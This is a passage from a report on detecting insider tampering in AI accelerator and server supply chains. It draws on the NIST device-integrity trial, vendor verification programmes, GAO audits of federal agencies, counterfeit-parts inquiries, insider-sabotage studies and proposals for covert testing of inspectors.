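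A buyer without the design file can still compare the delivered units with each other. It could photograph and X-ray a random sample of boards, measure their impedance, and record power use while each accelerator runs the same task. If 295 of 300 boards match and five differ, the buyer should examine those five more closely. Legitimate changes of supplier can also cause differences, so the buyer should ask the vendor for a dated list of them before the inspection begins.

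This comparison works against an insider who altered a few units, but not against one who altered them all. Buying a few units through another distributor, or keeping some from an earlier delivery, would help detect changes made at one factory or during one period, but not a Trojan that was in the chip's design from the start.

### When the design file or sample is wrong

Microscope inspection compares a chip with the designer's layout file, so it can detect a change that a foundry employee made after receiving the file. It will miss a Trojan that a design engineer added earlier, because the chip and the file will match, just as altered firmware matches a reference value calculated from it. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the finished design has not been tampered with.

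A foundry insider who can alter both the production copy of the design file and the copy sent to the laboratory can hide the change. The designer should therefore keep the approved version outside the foundry's control, record its hash and let the laboratory check that hash independently. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend protecting the file's integrity when the designer submits it, restricting access and logging every change.

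An altered sample causes different problems. If the sample and the delivery contain the same Trojan, they match and the delivery passes the test. If only the sample contains it, every genuine unit will look wrong, which should prompt the buyer to examine the sample. An insider could also submit a sample with unusually wide normal variation, so that the tester sets a loose alarm threshold. The buyer can make this harder by choosing several samples itself, from different production dates, and sending them to a laboratory before the vendor's staff know which units it picked.

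## Audits, surveys and trials of supplier assurance

Laboratory experiments measure what a check can detect under good conditions. A buyer also needs to know whether organisations carry out the checks and what those checks detect in ordinary deliveries. US government audits provide a good deal of evidence on whether organisations follow recommended practices, but almost nobody has published what the checks found.

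### NIST's trial on delivered computers

The closest thing to a field trial is a NIST project that compared laptops and servers with records their makers had created at the factory. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and the drive maker Seagate supplied equipment. The NSA, Eclypsium, IBM and the software company Archer contributed tools or expertise. Dell, HPE and Intel each provided one server. Lenovo's only involvement was a laptop that Intel supplied, and the equipment list includes no AI accelerators.

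The team checked the machines against their platform certificates, the factory's signed lists of components. Intel's tool, for example, read the motherboard, chassis, processor, memory, power supplies, drives and network devices, and the key in the machine's security chip. The Seagate drives also returned signed measurements of their firmware. The team compared these with values Seagate had provided privately, but noted that a published set would be better.

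The project showed that one buyer could run several manufacturers' tools within a single acceptance process and feed the results into one inventory. Some of the software was only a proof of concept. Eclypsium's scanner could flag unexpected or outdated firmware, but the team left checks against manufacturers' signed firmware manifests for later.

The team also tested whether the tools would reject a machine that did not match its records. It gave Intel's tool the factory data for a different computer, and then the wrong platform certificate, and the tool rejected both. In a third test, the team changed the hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the monitoring system detected the change.

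These tests used mismatched records or simulated hardware to represent a swapped part. Nobody tried to fool the tools, for example by programming a substitute drive to report the original's serial number. Diamond and colleagues state that the project was "neither a comprehensive test of all security components nor a red-team exercise" (one in which people play the attacker).

The project gives no detection rate for tampering by a hostile insider. The team chose three mismatches that the tools were designed to detect, and the tools caught all three. Even if those mismatches had been a random sample of real swaps, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The project also left out anything a customer cannot verify electronically, which would include an added chip that does not report itself.

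Repairs also create an opportunity for tampering. When one of Dell's technicians replaces a part in a server, a special tool generates a new component list, and Dell signs it with the same authority that signed the original. Without this step, every honest repair would later look like tampering. The trial did not test whether a dishonest technician with access to the tool could get a valid signature for an unauthorised swap, which might be possible unless Dell compares each new list with a repair order.

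### What vendors sell and what they publish

Several manufacturers sell checks of this kind. Dell (2023) describes component verification as an integral part of its whole PowerEdge server line. On its business PCs, the same service is a paid extra. The PC data sheet lists the motherboard, processor, memory, hard drive, network card and security chip among the parts covered. The stated purpose is to counter "product tampering between order and delivery", which leaves out earlier changes in the factory.

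HPE combines the platform certificate with a separate certificate for the server's identity. It also publishes the source code of its checking tool, so a buyer can see how the comparison works and run it without a network connection. Intel's Transparent Supply Chain gives PC and server manufacturers factory-floor tools that let their customers verify the authenticity and firmware version of systems and components.

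Intel has since started a programme called Assured Supply Chain, which gives customers a digital custody record for individual processors and a list of the countries involved in making each one. Intel (2026) announced that the programme covered a range of its processors for business PCs by March 2026, but did not mention servers or accelerators. The list can help buyers avoid a particular country, but it cannot show what a worker did inside an approved plant.

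None of these vendors appears to publish the results. A useful report would give how many delivered machines customers checked, how many failed, and how many of the failures had an innocent cause, such as a forgotten repair record. Dell may already be able to compile these figures, because one version of its PC service shows customers their verification results through Dell's online portal.

The figures vendors publish about their supplier audits can be misleading. Dell reports that it assessed 317 factories in 16 countries in 2021, but it audited them against an industry code that covers social, environmental and ethical standards, not tampering. Dell has separate security requirements for suppliers and visits potential suppliers to assess them. It also takes sample devices apart before choosing a supplier, which tests the samples but not what the factory ships a year later. The freight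 and logistics firms that carry its products audit their own security each year and send Dell the results.

### Whether government buyers follow the advice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has examined buyers rather than vendors. For *Information Technology* (2020), it checked whether 23 civilian agencies had adopted seven basic practices drawn from NIST's guidance. Fourteen had adopted none. The table uses the counts that GAO's Vijay D'Souza gave Congress five months later.

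| Practice | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee supply chain risk | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Way of identifying the agency's supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review of suppliers before purchase | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

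Together, the agencies had fully adopted 16 of a possible 161 practices, about 10%. The practice in the last row is the closest to an acceptance inspection, and only three agencies had written procedures for it.

Officials most often blamed a lack of federal guidance, and several said they were waiting for a new interagency council to issue it. GAO did not accept this explanation, because NIST had published such guidance in 2015 and the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. NIST's current work on AI data centres may therefore not change practice quickly.

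GAO also observed that a buyer typically knows only the firms it deals with directly. Its example was Dell, which in 2018 dealt directly with more than 150 factories and knew of over 300 others with which it had no contract. An agency buying from such a company is one step further from the insiders at those 300 factories.

#### What changed afterwards

GAO made 145 recommendations, one for each practice that an agency had not fully adopted. By May 2021, six of the 23 agencies had reported on their progress, and none had fully carried out its recommendations (D'Souza, 2021, *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*). The recommendations are in a version of the audit that GAO withheld from the public as sensitive, and its public summary does not track them. GAO's wider record gives a rough idea of the pace. By May 2024, agencies had not implemented 567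 (about 35%) of the 1,610 public cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

The Department of Defense did better, fully implementing four of the seven practices and partly implementing the other three, according to GAO's *Information and Communications Technology* (2023). It finished its strategy in July 2024, which left gaps in reviewing suppliers and detecting counterfeits before use, the practices most relevant to tampering. The department planned to close these gaps by December and March 2025 respectively. GAO still lists both as open, but it last published an update on them in July 2024, so the department may have made progress since.

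A separate GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon study whether to ask contractors where their products come from, was also still open in January 2026. The department said it would address this while carrying out a 2025 law that encourages vendors to trace their supply chains.

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories run some of the government's largest supercomputers, has had its supply chain security reviewed repeatedly. In 2012 GAO found weak procedures at the department and at the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, according to SecurityWeek's *The Government’s IT Supply Chain is Weak, Says GAO*. Energy was also among the 23 agencies in the 2020 audit. The latest review, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy’s Exposure to Information Technology* (2026), covers work from September 2022 to March 2025. It found progress,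 but the department still did not always assess the technology it bought, including purchases from vendors under foreign ownership or influence.

All of these audits checked whether an agency had a process, and some also checked whether staff followed it. For the 2020 review, auditors compared policies and other documents with set criteria and interviewed officials. An agency satisfied the practice on counterfeits if it had developed procedures to detect them, even if those procedures would not have caught one. Supermicro's 2025 audit of Company-1 went further than a document review, but it allegedly counted replicas and reached the wrong answer.

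Poor audit results do not show that anyone tampered with the agencies' equipment. But an agency with no detection procedure would have few ways of discovering tampering, so the absence of reports from such agencies is not reassuring.

### Reviews that examined the equipment

A few investigations examined the products themselves. GAO's 2020 report describes a major American software company that found malware on 20 percent of the computers it tested while investigating counterfeit software. Somebody had installed the malware after the machines left the factory, while a distributor, carrier or reseller had them. Because the company was looking for counterfeits, it probably chose sellers it already suspected, so the 20 percent does not apply to computers in general. GAO also describes a factory that put malicious code into storage devices while making network switches for an American company.

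In the largest inquiry of this kind, reported in 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in military electronics from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. It traced over 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% of those led to China. In a related test the same year, GAO's undercover buyers ordered 16 military-grade parts from online sellers, and none of the parts they received was genuine.

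Those numbers show that bad parts entered a supply chain whose buyers had strong reasons to keep them out, but they are weak evidence about insiders. Most counterfeiters want to sell old or cheap chips as better ones, and they often work through independent brokers, whereas an AI developer normally buys accelerators through the manufacturer's channels. Counterfeits are also easier to find than insider tampering, because a relabelled chip often has visible marks or fails a functional test. Still, a worker trying to slip an altered part into a delivery could use the same weak points that let counterfeits in.

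The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Supply Chain* (2017), a report by outside experts who advise the Pentagon, described instances that "may have been unsuccessful attacks" on important weapons through malicious parts. It did not identify the weapons or explain why the experts suspected attacks, and it said it was difficult to know whether such activity was widespread. Part of the difficulty is that well-made tampering can look like a design flaw when someone finds it.

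#### Trusted suppliers

The Pentagon's main defence against such tampering was to buy sensitive chips from "trusted" sources. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies to design and make these chips. The Board observed that the department judged trust by the supplier's pedigree, which does not involve testing each chip. Accreditation should make it harder for an unvetted person to reach the production line, but a supplier's pedigree does not change when an employee who has passed every check later turns dishonest.

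The Board listed Volkswagen's "defeat device", software that cheated emissions tests, among the confirmed cases of malicious insertion in commercial products. The cars came from the genuine manufacturer, so they would all have passed a check on their origin. The software was also designed to pass tests, as a careful insider's firmware would be.

The Board also concluded that the Pentagon, which bought less than 1% of the world's custom-designed chips, could not afford to maintain its own trusted foundry. It recommended getting access to advanced commercial foundries through a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust, and funding research into better technical checks. AI developers and cloud companies buy a much larger share of leading accelerators, so they may have more influence over a foundry's security than the Pentagon did.

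The Board also found that the department followed its security plans for weapons less closely after delivery. It found little evidence that staff maintained protection or documentation once a system was in service, even though the parts available by then often came from distributors with less reliable records. Data centres replace their hardware far sooner than armed forces do, but a developer would repeat the mistake if it inspected its first delivery thoroughly and then accepted spare parts without checking them.

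### Studies of insiders

Supplier audits rarely include data on individual employees. In the best-known study of insider sabotage, published in 2005, the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders had damaged their organisation's computer systems or data.

| Finding | Share of the 49 cases |
|---|---|
| A particular event, or series of events, triggered the attack | 92% |
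| The insider wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
| The insider was a former employee or contractor | 59% |

Most victims discovered the attack only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working. In the confirmed cases of altered devices, the first clue also came more often from an anomaly than from a routine check.

The findings support advice that many organisations already follow, such as cancelling a departing worker's access immediately and taking serious grievances as a warning, but they may be a poor guide to tampering with AI hardware. Someone paid to alter a server's firmware wants nobody to notice, unlike an angry former administrator who wants the damage to be felt. Such a person may have no grievance, and must be working at the vendor or one of its contractors when making the change. Eddie Tipton, who rigged lottery computers for years while employed by their developer,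 fits this description much better than the typical saboteur in the study.

The 49 cases also concern the victims' own systems, not products on their way to customers, so monitoring an employer's staff for disgruntlement could miss the insiders who matter most to an AI developer. The fraud examiners' 2026 survey is much newer and larger, but it does not cover altered products. No published survey appears to estimate how often electronics factory workers tamper with the products they make.

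### What AI companies have disclosed

AI developers say more about protecting model weights from their own staff than about inspecting the servers that hold them. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. This level of security was not required to withstand sophisticated insiders. The announcement did not include results from inspections of delivered hardware.

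Cloud companies have revealed somewhat more. CoreWeave reported a BMC flaw to Supermicro, and Microsoft and Google helped to organise shared firmware reviews. These disclosures concern vulnerabilities in a product line and do not cover how many servers a company inspected on arrival, or whether it ever found one that somebody had altered.

Companies have understandable reasons for keeping this information private. An insider who knew the sample size could estimate the risk of being caught, and a customer that accused a supplier of tampering might harm a relationship it depends on. Several buyers could avoid both problems by reporting to a neutral body that published only combined totals. A total of zero would also be informative if the body gave the number of inspections and the method used.

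### Measuring detection directly

*Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a chip security workshop that NIST held in February 2024 with 98 participants, mostly from government and industry. It found that people who notice weaknesses struggle to justify fixing them to senior managers, because the return on supply chain security is hard to quantify. Participants called for standard security metrics. One speaker, from the US defence research agency DARPA, warned that a metric is meaningful only for a defined threat. For instance, a supplier's audit score might be a fairly good measure of its protection against thieves but a very poor measure of its protection against a dishonest firmware engineer.

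A buyer could test how well its own inspectors detect tampering. An outside team would alter a known number of servers, mix them with untouched ones and send them all through the normal receiving process, without telling the staff which had been altered. If the staff found 18 of 20 altered servers, the true detection rate for those alterations would probably lie between 68% and 99%. The buyer could also count false alarms, which the NIST project did not measure.

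Airport security shows why covert testing could be worth the trouble. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had trained staff, equipment and written procedures, so an audit of those alone would probably have missed the problem.

The result would apply only to the kinds of change the team made. A team could swap a drive, load old firmware or add a small circuit board, but it could not put a Trojan in a finished accelerator. A trial that starts at the buyer's loading dock would also not test the vendor's controls. The vendor could test those by making the harmless swaps suggested earlier for checking witnesses, and by changing firmware and device keys in the same way. Buyers could ask in their contracts for the results of such tests, along with the usual evidence that the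 supplier has a policy.
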